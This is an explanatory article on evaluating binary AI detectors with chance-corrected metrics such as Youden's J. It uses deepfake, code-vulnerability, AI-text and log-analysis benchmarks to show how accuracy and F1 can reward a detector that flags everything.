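# Chance-corrected metrics for binary detection evaluations of AI models

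## Why flagging everything can look like good detection

A binary detection evaluation measures how well a detector answers a yes-or-no question about each item in a test set, where the evaluator already knows the correct answers. The detector can be any model, classifier or prompt. The question might be whether a piece of code has a vulnerability, whether a cited paper exists, whether a machine wrote a text, or whether an answer is deceptive. Items for which the correct answer is yes are positives, and the rest are negatives. The detector flags an item when it answers yes. A metric summarizes the detector's answers in one number.

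Chance-corrected metrics are designed so that guessing scores zero on average, because guessing can score well on several of the most common alternatives. Researchers comparing human raters' judgements had versions of them in the 1950s, and weather forecasters use them routinely.

### Four counts and the rates built on them

Every verdict falls into one of four cells. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide maintained by meteorologists, illustrates them with an invented year of daily rain forecasts, in which a positive is a day when it rained:

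| | Rain (105 days) | No rain (260 days) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of rain (a flag) | 82 true positives (TP) | 38 false positives (FP) |
| Forecast of no rain | 23 false negatives (FN) | 222 true negatives (TN) |

The usual rates follow from these counts:

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of positives that the detector flags, TP / (TP + FN). Here it is 82/105, or 0.78. Other names for it are recall, sensitivity and detection rate.
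- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that the detector flags, FP / (FP + TN): 38/260, or 0.15.
- The base rate, p, is the share of positives among all items: 105/365, or 0.29.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly positive, TP / (TP + FP): 82/120, or 0.68.
- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, (TP + TN) / total: 304/365, or 0.83.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which simplifies to 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN): 164/225, or 0.73.

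TPR and FPR each use a single column of the table, so a wetter or drier year would not change them as long as the forecaster's performance on rainy days and on dry days stayed the same. Precision, accuracy and F1 mix the columns, so they change with the base rate and are hard to interpret on their own. A forecaster who predicted "no rain" every day of that year would have been right on 260 days out of 365, or 71% of the time, which makes an accuracy of 83% less impressive than it sounds.

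### What a guesser scores

An uninformed strategy is one whose flags do not depend on the truth. Suppose it flags a share q of the items at random, so that q = 1 means flagging everything and q = 0 means flagging nothing. Because the flags fall blindly, they land on the same share of the positives as of the negatives, and TPR and FPR both equal q on average. As shares of the whole test set, the four counts become TP = pq, FP = (1 − p)q, FN = p(1 − q) and TN = (1 − p)(1 − q). Substituting them into the definitions gives:

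- accuracy = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)
- precision = pq / q = p
- F1 = 2pq / (p + q)

Flagging everything therefore gets recall 1, accuracy p, precision p and F1 = 2p / (1 + p). Flagging nothing gets accuracy 1 − p and recall 0. Its F1 is 0 by the count formula, and its precision is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. *The Dutch Draw* (van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues, 2022) derives expected scores like these for most common metrics. Its guesser flags a fixed number of randomly drawn items, which makes the F1 formula exact. If the guesser flagged each item independently with a fixed probability, the number of flags would vary and the formula would be a close approximation.

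A guesser maximizes accuracy by giving every item the majority verdict, which scores the larger of p, the base rate, and 1 − p. A guesser maximizes F1 by flagging everything, even when positives are rare. Expected F1 is 2pq / (p + q), where q is the share of items flagged, and it rises with q at every base rate above zero because its slope is 2p² / (p + q)². Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved that flagging everything is optimal in this case in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*. With no skill, a guesser who flags everything gets an F1 of 0.02 when 1% of items are positive, 0.18 at 10%, 0.67 at 50% and 0.95 at 90%.

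Tuning a detector for F1 can make it flag everything, even if nobody is trying to game the metric. Many detectors output a probability, and the evaluator picks a threshold above which an item counts as flagged. Lipton and colleagues showed that when those probabilities are well calibrated, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the best achievable F1. A detector that has learned nothing except the base rate, p, outputs p for every item. Its best F1 is 2p / (1 + p), so the threshold is p / (1 + p), which is always less than p, and the detector flags every item. In their case study, on tagging biomedical articles with a vocabulary of 26,853 terms, the same mechanism would lead a system to assign rare terms frequently if it had lost its useful features for them.

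One defence is to report the best uninformed score next to the detector's own. Van de Bijl and colleagues propose this as a minimum requirement for any new classifier, and *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* (2023) proves that no rule that ignores the items' content gives a stronger baseline, for any metric that does not depend on the order of the items. Trained models can score below such a baseline. In a heart-disease dataset with 139 positives among 303 patients, flagging every patient gives an F1 of 0.629. When van de Bijl and colleagues trained five standard algorithms on nine tenths of the dataset and tested them on the rest, the decision tree and the nearest-neighbour classifier both had a lower F1 than flagging everyone. The test set had only about 30 patients, so this is weak evidence about the two algorithms in general.

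### The case of VendorBench-100

*VendorBench-100*, a deepfake benchmark from July 2026 (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues), shows how large the effect can be in practice. It tested 36 detectors on 100 images, 79 fake and 21 real. Five detectors were commercial services, seven were general-purpose vision-language models prompted for a verdict, and 24 were open-source classifiers. An image counted as flagged if the detector's score for "fake" was at least 0.5.

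The table compares five of them with flagging everything. The numbers of flagged images follow from the published rates. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, so scores unrelated to the true labels have an AUROC of 0.5.

| Detector | Fakes flagged (of 79) | Real images flagged (of 21) | Accuracy | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
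| Flag everything | 79 | 21 | 0.790 | 0.883 | 0.500 |
| dima806_ai_vs_real (open-source) | 79 | 19 | 0.810 | 0.893 | 0.655 |
| GLM-5.2 (vision-language model) | 71 | 21 | 0.710 | 0.830 | 0.470 |
| TruthScan (commercial) | 28 | 0 | 0.490 | 0.523 | 0.923 |
| Hive (commercial) | 24 | 0 | 0.450 | 0.466 | 0.900 |
| DeCLIP (open-source) | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.000 | 0.275 |

GLM-5.2 flagged all 21 real images as fake, yet it ranked fifth out of 36 on both accuracy (71.0%) and F1 (0.830). Flagging every image without examining any would have scored higher on both, at 79% and 0.883. The model left only eight images unflagged, and all eight were fakes. A random draw of eight images from this set would be all fakes about one time in seven, so this result is weak evidence of anything beyond a lack of skill.

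Only three of the 36 detectors beat the flag-everything rule on accuracy, and the same three beat it on F1. Two of them, the commercial services Neural Defend and Reality Defender, caught most fakes and left most real images unflagged. The third, dima806_ai_vs_real, differs from the flag-everything rule by two images, so beating the rule is necessary but not enough to show good detection.

Deshmukh and colleagues anticipated this problem and ranked the detectors by the Matthews correlation coefficient, a chance-corrected metric that puts GLM-5.2 in 33rd place. They ran each detector once on a small set of deliberately hard images, reported no confidence intervals, and collected some of the vision-language models' answers through browser automation. The counts illustrate the arithmetic well but are weak evidence about which product to buy.

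### Correcting for chance

A metric is chance-corrected when it gives every uninformed strategy the same expected score, whatever share of the items the strategy flags. Accuracy isn't chance-corrected, because guessers' expected scores on VendorBench-100 range from 0.21 to 0.79 depending on how often they flag. F1 isn't either, with a range from 0 to 0.883. Precision comes close on any one test set, because every guesser that flags something has an expected precision of p, the base rate. But this means that the precision expected from guessing changes between test sets with different base rates. GLM-5.2's precision of 0.77 on VendorBench-100 is slightly worse than guessing, but the same score would be excellent on a test set where one item in ten is positive.

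The general recipe for a correction is

corrected score = (score − chance score) / (best score − chance score)

which sets the chance level at 0 and the best score at 1. Forecasters call the result a skill score, and the Bureau of Meteorology's *Australian Water Information Dictionary* defines it in the same form, with a reference forecast in the place of chance. The formula leaves two things open, and Lippitt, Bedrick and Carlson (2026), in *Adjusted Similarity Measures and a Violation of Expectations*, treat both the model of chance and the best score as choices that change what the result means.

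Chance could mean a fair coin flip, which has an expected accuracy of 1/2 at any base rate, so the corrected accuracy is (accuracy − 0.5) / 0.5. On VendorBench-100, GLM-5.2 then scores 0.42, TruthScan −0.02, and the flag-everything rule 0.58. The correction doesn't change their ranking. Tian, Chinchilli and colleagues (2024) review this statistic as Bennett's S in *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions* and report the complaint that it only rescales raw agreement and adjusts for nothing. The complaint is right by the definition above, since guessers with different flag rates still get different scores.

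The chance baseline could instead be a guesser that flags images at random, as often as the detector does, as in Cohen's kappa. GLM-5.2 flagged 92 of the 100 images, and a guesser with 92 random flags has an expected accuracy of 0.744. The corrected score is (0.710 − 0.744) / (1 − 0.744), or −0.13. TruthScan flagged 28 images, so its matching guesser has an expected accuracy of 0.372, and its corrected score is 0.19. A detector that flags everything scores 0, because its matching guesser also flags everything. This correction reverses the order of the two detectors and gives a random guesser an expected score of 0 at any flag rate.

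Forecasters often prefer a stricter baseline than either of these. JWGFVR remarks that random chance is usually not the best comparison in meteorology and suggests the long-term average instead. The nearest equivalent here is always giving the majority verdict, which has an accuracy of 0.79. This is a sensible baseline, but the resulting score is no longer strictly chance-corrected. Flagging everything scores 0 and flagging nothing scores −2.76, even though neither strategy distinguishes positives from negatives.

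The best score is usually 1, the score of a perfect detector, but Lippitt and colleagues also discuss using the highest score possible given how many items the detector flagged. TruthScan flagged 28 of 100 images and got 49 right (28 fakes and 21 real ones), the most any detector could get right with 28 flags. Its corrected score is 0.19 relative to a perfect detector and 1.00 relative to the best possible use of 28 flags. The second version doesn't penalize TruthScan for the 51 fakes it missed, and a detector that flagged one fake and nothing else would also score 1.00. Anyone reporting a corrected score therefore has to say which version they used.

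Some of these choices disappear if we start with a better metric, balanced accuracy, which is the mean of TPR and the true negative rate (1 − FPR). A random guesser with flag rate q has an expected balanced accuracy of (q + 1 − q) / 2, which is 1/2 for every q, so the coin and the matching guesser give the same correction. The *balanced_accuracy_score* function in scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, applies this correction when the user sets the "adjusted" option. For yes-or-no verdicts, the result is Youden's J, or TPR minus FPR.

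### No discrimination, or a badly placed threshold

GLM-5.2 and TruthScan both scored below the flag-everything rule on accuracy and F1, but for different reasons. GLM-5.2's scores hardly separate fakes from real images. Its AUROC is 0.470, so moving the threshold would only trade one kind of error for the other, and fixing the problem would take a different detector. TruthScan ranks a random fake above a random real image 92% of the time, but it missed 51 fakes because a threshold of 0.5 was far too high for the scores it produces on these images. Lowering the threshold would catch many more fakes but add some false alarms.

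Correcting for chance does not by itself distinguish these faults. Hive and an open-source classifier, bombek1_siglip_dinov2, have nearly the same TPR minus FPR on VendorBench-100, 0.304 and 0.316, but their AUROCs are 0.900 and 0.649. Hive's threshold is cautious, and changing it could improve Hive's TPR minus FPR much more than a threshold change could improve the other detector's.

DeCLIP gives the same verdicts as a rule that flags nothing, so every chance-corrected metric that is defined for such a rule scores it at chance level. But its AUROC of 0.275 means that real images usually got higher "fake" scores than fake images did. This backwards ranking is visible because Deshmukh and colleagues kept each detector's documented label convention and did not flip any of them after seeing the results. If a detector returns only yes or no, an evaluator has no ranking to inspect and would have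 to rerun it with stricter and more lenient instructions to find out which fault it has.

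## Building a test set that exposes a detector that flags everything

TPR minus FPR gives no credit for flagging everything, but it requires a test set with negatives, and it means little if those negatives are too easy. The evaluator decides whether to include negatives and how hard to make them before running a detector, along with several other choices that can distort the score.

### Include negatives

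EVMbench is a benchmark for AI agents that look for flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes 117 known vulnerabilities from 40 audits. In the detection task, an agent's score depends on how many of these it finds. An agent that reports five of these gets the same score as one that reports the same five and 500 imaginary flaws. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot reliably tell whether an extra finding is a false alarm or a real flaw that the human auditors missed.

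In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) ran 26 agent configurations on the same task. The best found 47.5% of the vulnerabilities, but they point out that their version doesn't penalize false positives either, so an audit firm can't use the figure to estimate how many false reports it would have to sort through. One remedy would be to add repositories in which developers have already fixed the known flaws and count how often an agent still reports them.

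Without negatives, changing the prompt can also seem to improve a model's skill. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether pieces of code were vulnerable and varied the wording of the request. One prompt stressed that recognizing safe code keeps development running smoothly, and another that missing a vulnerability could cause a breach. On a set of Java code in which every item was vulnerable, GPT 5.2's recall was 44% with the first prompt and 72% with the second. On a set of C and C++ code with equal numbers of vulnerable and repaired functions, the second prompt raised recall from 69% to 91%, but it also raised the FPR from 67% to 89%. The model flagged more code but was no better at telling which code was vulnerable.

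With a neutral prompt, Mistral Small 3 had the highest recall of the eight models on the all-vulnerable sets, at 84% for Java and 96% for Python. On the C and C++ set, it flagged 82% of the vulnerable functions and 83% of the repaired ones. Because the languages differ, the model may still have had some real skill in Java and Python, but we can't tell from sets without negatives.

### Match negatives to positives

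The C and C++ functions came from PrimeVul, a dataset introduced in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024). They built it partly because ordinary negatives are too easy. Most functions in a codebase look nothing like the vulnerable ones, so a detector can do well by recognizing the kind of code in which vulnerabilities tend to occur. PrimeVul therefore includes 5,480 pairs, each with a vulnerable function and the same function after developers fixed it. The two versions share at least 80% of their text, and the fix may be as small as a changed buffer size or an added check.

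The detector judges the two versions separately, which gives four possible outcomes. The last column shows how often each would occur if a guesser flagged each function independently with probability q.

| Outcome | Vulnerable version | Fixed version | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (P-C) | flagged | not flagged | q(1 − q) |
| Both vulnerable (P-V) | flagged | flagged | q² |
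| Both benign (P-B) | not flagged | not flagged | (1 − q)² |
| Reversed (P-R) | not flagged | flagged | q(1 − q) |

The main score is usually P-C, the share of pairs in which the detector classifies both functions correctly. Flagging everything or flagging nothing scores 0, and flipping a fair coin for each function scores 1/4 on average. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) cites a published table in which calling every function vulnerable had the best F1, 0.67, but a P-C of 0. In the same table, LineVul, a trained detector, had an F1 of 0.64 and a P-C of 0.02.

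P-C still isn't chance-corrected, because guessers' expected scores range from 0 to 1/4. If the detector sees both versions together, as in *TREAT* (2025), the expected score can reach 1/2, because a guesser can flag exactly one of the two at random. Subtracting P-R, the share of reversed pairs, corrects this. TPR is P-C + P-V and FPR is P-V + P-R, so P-C minus P-R equals TPR minus FPR, which has an expected value of 0 for all of these guessers. *AEGIS* (2026) reports this difference as VP-S.

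The correction changes how we should read PrimeVul's best-known result. GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, got 12.9% of the 564 test pairs right, while a random guesser got 22.7%. Ding and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was no better than guessing. But the guesser also reversed 24.7% of the pairs, and GPT-4 reversed only 8.3%. GPT-4 usually gave two nearly identical functions the same verdict, which lowers its P-C but doesn't show whether it can tell them apart. The percentages imply that it gave different verdicts on 120 pairs and got 73 of them right. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time, so GPT-4 probably had a little skill. Its TPR minus FPR was 0.046, which is far too low to be useful.

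More recent models do better, but by less than their general progress might suggest. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* found P-C between 7% and 18% for the models it tested on PrimeVul. It also cites a much higher result, 64%, from a multi-agent system that first works out how the code is supposed to behave. *SBVUL* (2026), which tests whether models can locate vulnerabilities at the level of individual statements, reports between 23.5% and 42%. When Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 got a pair wrong, they mostly flagged both versions, whereas Qwen 3.8 mostly flagged neither. Publishing all four outcomes is therefore worthwhile.

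A perfect score may not be possible on these pairs. Ding and colleagues manually checked samples of PrimeVul's vulnerable functions and found that 86% to 92% of the labels were right, depending on the labelling method. They also note that a function's safety often depends on code elsewhere in the program, which the detector doesn't see.

### Decide what counts as a negative

Some test items can't be labeled until someone sets a rule for them. For example, if a person writes an abstract and an AI model polishes it, flagging the abstract would be a false alarm at a university that allows AI polishing but a hit at one that bans it.

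Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested two commercial detectors of AI-written text, Pangram and GPTZero. They took 306 abstracts published in 2013–2015, before language models could have written them, and had Gemini 3 Flash produce several kinds of rewrite, including an edited version of each abstract and a new abstract written from the article alone. At a threshold of 0.5, neither detector flagged any of the originals. Pangram flagged 64.4% of the edited abstracts and 97.4% of the new ones, while GPTZero flagged 37.6% and 84.3%.

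Depending on the rule, the same verdicts give very different values of TPR minus FPR:

| Positives | Negatives | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI abstracts | Untouched originals | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Edited abstracts | Untouched originals | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| New AI abstracts | Edited abstracts | 0.33 | 0.47 |

Pangram is better at finding any trace of AI, and GPTZero is better at leaving edited human work alone at this threshold, though neither does that well. The "light" edits were also heavier than the name suggests, because the prompt asked the model to improve the prose and make it sound more human, not just correct grammar. The results therefore don't show how often the detectors would flag text that had only been spell-checked.

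Negatives also need labels that the evaluator can trust. Pangram flagged 14.9% of 336 original abstracts from 2023–2025, and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Karr and colleagues decline to call these false positive rates because some authors may have used AI. The rates varied widely by field. Pangram, for example, flagged 2.1% of the chemistry abstracts and 26.6% of the theology abstracts. This could reflect differences in writing style, AI use, or both, and the published text alone isn't enough to tell which.

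### Report easy and hard negatives separately

If a share w of the negatives is hard, then

overall FPR = w × (FPR on hard negatives) + (1 − w) × (FPR on easy negatives)

An evaluator can lower a detector's FPR by adding easy negatives to the test set, without changing the detector. Suppose a detector has a TPR of 0.80 and flags 1% of easy negatives and 60% of hard ones. With 950 easy and 50 hard negatives, its overall FPR is about 0.04, so its TPR minus FPR is about 0.76. On the hard negatives alone, its TPR minus FPR is 0.20.

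A detector can score high accuracy on BigVul, an older vulnerability dataset, while wrongly flagging many fixed functions. Ding and colleagues trained the model StarCoder2 on BigVul and measured 96.2% accuracy on its test set. But when they tested the model on pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions from BigVul, it flagged 44% of the fixed ones. The 44% is rough because BigVul's labels are unreliable. In an earlier manual check, only about a quarter of the functions labeled vulnerable really were.

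Averaging can also hide a difference between two detectors. If half the negatives in the abstracts study were untouched originals and half were edited, Pangram and GPTZero would both have a TPR minus FPR of about 0.65 for finding new AI abstracts. Separate rates would show that Pangram makes more false alarms on edited text but catches more of the new abstracts.

### Count the same unit on both sides

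A long document or log rarely fits into one prompt, so evaluators split it into chunks and must then decide whether a chunk or the whole document counts as an item. Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, use a different unit for each class. In their benchmark, AuditBench, models judge whether computer activity logs show an attack. An attack scenario counts as one hit if the model flags any of its chunks, while every flagged chunk of a benign scenario counts as a separate false alarm.

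Counting a scenario as a hit when any of its chunks is flagged gives a guesser several chances at each hit. If a scenario has n chunks and a guesser flags each independently with probability q, the chance of a hit is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, which is larger than q whenever n is above 1 and q is between 0 and 1. In the part of AuditBench drawn from a public US military research dataset, the five attack scenarios have between 1,077 and 2,714 log lines. At 400 lines per chunk, that makes 3, 5, 5, 7 and 6 chunks. The table compares each model's hit rate minus false alarm rate with the expected score of a guesser who flags chunks at random, as often as the model flags benign ones.

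| Model | Attacks found | Benign chunks flagged | Hit rate − false alarm rate | Random guesser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5 of 5 | 12 of 145 | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 mini | 5 of 5 | 12 of 145 | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 of 5 | 24 of 145 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 of 5 | 115 of 145 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 5 | 116 of 145 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 0.20 is no better than random flagging at the same rate would earn. Randomly flagging one chunk in three would score 0.53 on average. The two GPT-5 models clearly beat random guessing, but five attacks are too few to estimate their hit rates well.

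To fix this, the evaluator could count whole scenarios on both sides and make their lengths similar, or label each chunk of an attack scenario and count chunks throughout. If only the counting changed, a guesser would flag the benign scenarios more often than the attacks, because the benign ones have up to 28 chunks each. A guesser who flagged one chunk in three would score about −0.07.

The benchmark's 145 benign chunks also mix easy and hard negatives. By the same arithmetic, 87 come from ordinary activity and 58 from activity that had triggered a false alert in an existing detection system. GPT-5's pooled FPR of 8% would be the same whether its 12 false alarms were all in the hard group, for an FPR of 21% there, or all in the easy one.

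In AuditBench's other tasks, the models have to find particular events, and Anand and colleagues calculate the FPR by dividing the number of false alarms by the number of log lines. Gemini 2.5 Pro found both data thefts in one set of logs and raised 22 false alarms. The logs have 59,948 lines, so the FPR is 0.04% and TPR minus FPR is above 0.999, even though only 2 of the 24 reported thefts were real. When a model reports events instead of classifying each line, the number of false alarms per log or per hour is easier to interpret.

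Evaluators also have to define a flag the same way for both classes. Some count a hit only if the detector gives the right reason. In *Beyond True or False* (2026), Llama-3.1-8b's recall on vulnerable code was over 80% by verdict alone and below 10% when its reasoning had to be right. But if any flag on fixed code still counts as a false alarm, a detector that flags everything for random reasons gets a TPR near 0 and an FPR of 1, so its TPR minus FPR is close to −1. *SBVUL* describes a more even rule, under which a flag on fixed code is a false alarm only if the explanation points to the flaw that the developers fixed. However, this rule leaves out false alarms about other supposed flaws in the fixed code.

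### Set rules for missing answers in advance

Models sometimes refuse to answer, say they are unsure, or return text that the scoring program can't read. Leaving those items out can flatter a detector, because they may be the ones it would have got wrong. Suppose a test has 100 positives and 100 negatives, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
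| Positives | 54 | 6 | 40 |
| Negatives | 9 | 81 | 10 |

The score depends heavily on what happens to the 50 missing answers:

| Rule for a missing answer | TPR | FPR | TPR − FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the item | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Count it as flagged | 0.94 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Count it as not flagged | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Count it as wrong | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.35 |

Dropping unanswered items can make a detector that caught 54 of 100 positives look as if it caught 90%. It's usually best to score these items according to what would happen in use. If they would go through without a check, they should count as not flagged, and if a person would review them, they should count as flagged. Both rules keep every uninformed strategy at an expected score of 0. Counting missing answers as wrong is useful as a worst case, but it isn't chance-corrected, since a detector that never answers would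 score −1.

The evaluator should also set a maximum number of retries beforehand and apply it to every detector. Shahriar and colleagues repeat a request when they can't read the answer, and Anand and colleagues wrote a special parser for badly formatted output. Both are reasonable ways to avoid marking a detector down for a missing bracket. It helps to report the share of missing answers separately for positives and negatives. In the invented example the shares are 40% and 10%, so whether an answer is missing is itself evidence about the true label.

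### Add the uninformed strategies to the results table

Every results table should have rows for flagging everything, flagging nothing, and flagging at random at each detector's own rate. Here is what they add to two of the results that Shahriar and colleagues obtained with a neutral prompt on 435 PrimeVul pairs:

| Strategy | Share flagged | F1 | TPR − FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 100% | 0.667 | 0 |
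| GPT 5.2 | 88% | 0.652 | 0.04 |
| Random, at GPT 5.2's rate | 88% | 0.638 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68% | 0.618 | 0.10 |
| Random, at Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate | 68% | 0.577 | 0 |
| Flag nothing | 0% | 0 | 0 |

GPT 5.2 has a higher F1 than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but most of that lead comes from flagging more functions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is somewhat better at telling vulnerable functions from fixed ones, though neither model is good at it.

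The evaluator should produce the random rows by scoring many sets of random verdicts with the same program used for the real ones, then averaging the results. If the average TPR minus FPR is clearly different from 0, as it would be with AuditBench's mixed units, the scoring is at fault, and the evaluator can fix it before publishing anything about the detectors.

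## Scoring yes-or-no verdicts with Youden's J

Youden's J is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate:

J = TPR − FPR

For the year of rain forecasts in the first section, TPR was 82/105 and FPR was 38/260, so J is 0.78 − 0.15, or 0.63. Medical researchers usually write the formula as sensitivity + specificity − 1, which gives the same number because specificity is 1 − FPR.

J has two properties that make it useful for detection evaluations, and each takes one line to prove:

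- Every uninformed strategy has an expected J of 0. Its expected TPR and FPR both equal q, the share of items it flags, and q − q = 0.
- J doesn't depend on the test set's base rate, because TPR uses only the positives and FPR only the negatives.

If the rain year had included twice as many dry days and the forecaster had done equally well on them, precision would have fallen from 0.68 to 0.52, but J would have stayed at 0.63.

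A detector that flags everything or nothing scores exactly 0. A random guesser's J on any one test set will be slightly above or below 0 by luck. J ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative J means the detector flags a larger share of negatives than of positives. Reversing all its verdicts would turn a J of −0.3 into 0.3.

J is also easy to see on a plot with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical axis, where each detector is a point. Uninformed strategies lie on the diagonal from the bottom left (flagging nothing) to the top right (flagging everything). At any FPR, the diagonal's height equals that FPR, so J is the vertical distance from the diagonal to the detector's point. Detectors with the same J lie on a line parallel to the diagonal. A perfect detector has a J of 1 and is in the top left corner.

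If a detector outputs scores, each threshold gives a different point, and the points trace a curve. *Evaluating cutpoints for the MHI-5 and MCS using the GHQ-12*, which compares ways to set cut-offs for health questionnaires, describes choosing the threshold with the highest J, where the curve is furthest above the diagonal. An evaluator who does this should choose the threshold on data separate from the test set, because the highest J on the test set will partly reflect luck.

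### From tornado forecasts to medical tests

The formula is older than its name. In 1884, John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of an experiment in tornado forecasting. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled his 2,803 forecasts, which covered 18 districts over three months:

| | Tornado (51) | No tornado (2,752) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of a tornado | 28 | 72 |
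| Forecast of no tornado | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's accuracy was 96.6%. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%. In November, C. S. Peirce proposed TPR minus FPR in a *Science* paper, *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*. On this measure, Finley's forecasts score 28/51 − 72/2,752, or 0.523, and always forecasting "no tornado" scores 0.

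Later meteorologists reinvented the measure at least twice. Kuipers's performance index, a Dutch version from 1954, was nearly the same but corrected for chance with historical weather frequencies instead of those in the sample. In 1987, Flueck introduced a measure identical to the original and called it the "true skill statistic".

In *Index for rating diagnostic tests* (1950), the statistician W. J. Youden sought an objective way to rate imperfect medical tests and to decide whether two tests really differ in how well they separate ill people from healthy ones. According to *New patient-oriented summary measure of net total gain in certainty*, he defined J as 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. This form is convenient if a results table gives the FPR and the false negative rate (FNR), which is 1 − TPR. Doctors still use the index. In *From blue November to broader diagnosis*, Silveira,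 Rocha and colleagues (2025) give the rule of thumb that a diagnostic test is only useful if its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1, which means J must be above 0.

Machine-learning researchers sometimes call J "informedness", but they more often report balanced accuracy, the mean of TPR and 1 − FPR, which equals (1 + J) / 2. The two metrics always rank detectors in the same order, but differences between detectors are half as large in balanced accuracy. A balanced accuracy of 0.55 can look respectable to a reader who forgets that guessing scores 0.50, but it corresponds to a J of only 0.10.

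### Knowing and guessing

Peirce derived the formula by imagining a forecaster who is infallible on some occasions and guesses on the rest. Suppose a detector "knows" the answer for a share k of the positives and the same share of the negatives, and flags each remaining item with probability g. Then

- TPR = k + (1 − k)g
- FPR = (1 − k)g

and subtracting the second line from the first leaves J = k. By this reading, Finley did as well as someone who knew the outcome 52% of the time and forecast a tornado on about 5% of the other occasions.

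Murphy explains that Peirce treated two forecasting methods as equally successful if they would produce the same four counts in the long run. The imaginary forecaster could therefore stand in for Finley in the derivation, even if Finley worked differently. But a different imaginary forecaster could produce the same counts.

For example, a detector might have some degree of suspicion about every item and flag those above a threshold. A common version of this model assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve for the positives and another of the same width for the negatives. The distance between the two centres, measured in standard deviations, is then

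separation = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

where z(x) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share x of the area below it. Psychologists call this distance d′. Finley's results fit this model with a separation of 2.1, and in it he neither knows nor merely guesses the outcome on any occasion.

We can't determine from one pair of rates which model is right, because each model has two adjustable numbers and can match any TPR and FPR between 0 and 1, as long as TPR is at least as high as FPR. (If TPR is lower, the know-or-guess model doesn't fit, because the share of answers the detector knows would have to be negative.) The models differ on what happens when a detector becomes more cautious without learning anything. If it knows some answers and guesses the rest, TPR and FPR fall by the same amount, so J stays the same. If it has degrees of suspicion, the separation stays the same, but J can rise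 or fall.

A third interpretation of J assumes nothing about how the detector works. We can picture drawing one positive and one negative at random. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* shows that J equals the chance that both verdicts are correct minus the chance that both are wrong. This is the same subtraction as P-C minus P-R in the previous section, with random pairs instead of matched ones.

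### The AWS Deception Benchmark

In September 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) released a benchmark that tests whether models can distinguish vulnerable code from code that only looks vulnerable. AWS's *The state of AI for security* describes 14,822 samples in 16 programming languages, of which 9,695 count towards the score. AWS mixes the unscored samples in with the scored ones and keeps all the labels secret to make it harder to tune a system to the benchmark.

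In 6,988 of the scored samples, the vulnerable and safe versions differ by a subtle fix in the code. In the other 2,707, the code is the same but its surroundings differ. For instance, a network rule might block the requests an attacker would need to make. AWS writes that models did worse on this second group, but its table of results combines the two groups.

AWS generated the samples, tested them on frontier models, and made harder or dropped the ones the models easily got right. Several reviewers then checked each label without seeing each other's decisions. If they couldn't agree, AWS moved the sample to the unscored group instead of changing its label. A human review of 100 scored samples found no errors, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%.

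AWS gave 12 models a direct prompt and a "proof-of-exploit" prompt, which asks for proof that an attacker could really exploit the flaw. These are the results for six of them, with J calculated from the published error rates:

| Model | TPR, direct | FPR, direct | J, direct | TPR, proof | FPR, proof | J, proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
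| Mistral Large | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.01 | 0.794 | 0.493 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.998 | 0.957 | 0.04 | 0.836 | 0.325 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.991 | 0.925 | 0.07 | 0.769 | 0.586 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.985 | 0.810 | 0.18 | 0.664 | 0.101 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.978 | 0.747 | 0.23 | 0.808 | 0.318 | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.948 | 0.415 | 0.53 | 0.832 | 0.249 | 0.58 |

With the direct prompt, recall is close to useless for comparing these models. In AWS's table, Claude Opus 5 has by far the highest J but the lowest recall of the 12 models, at 94.8%. The other 11 caught between 97.8% and 100% of real vulnerabilities, mostly by flagging nearly everything, and none had a J above 0.23. AWS writes that the models caught "up to 95 percent" of real vulnerabilities, but that figure is close to the lowest rate in its table, not the highest.

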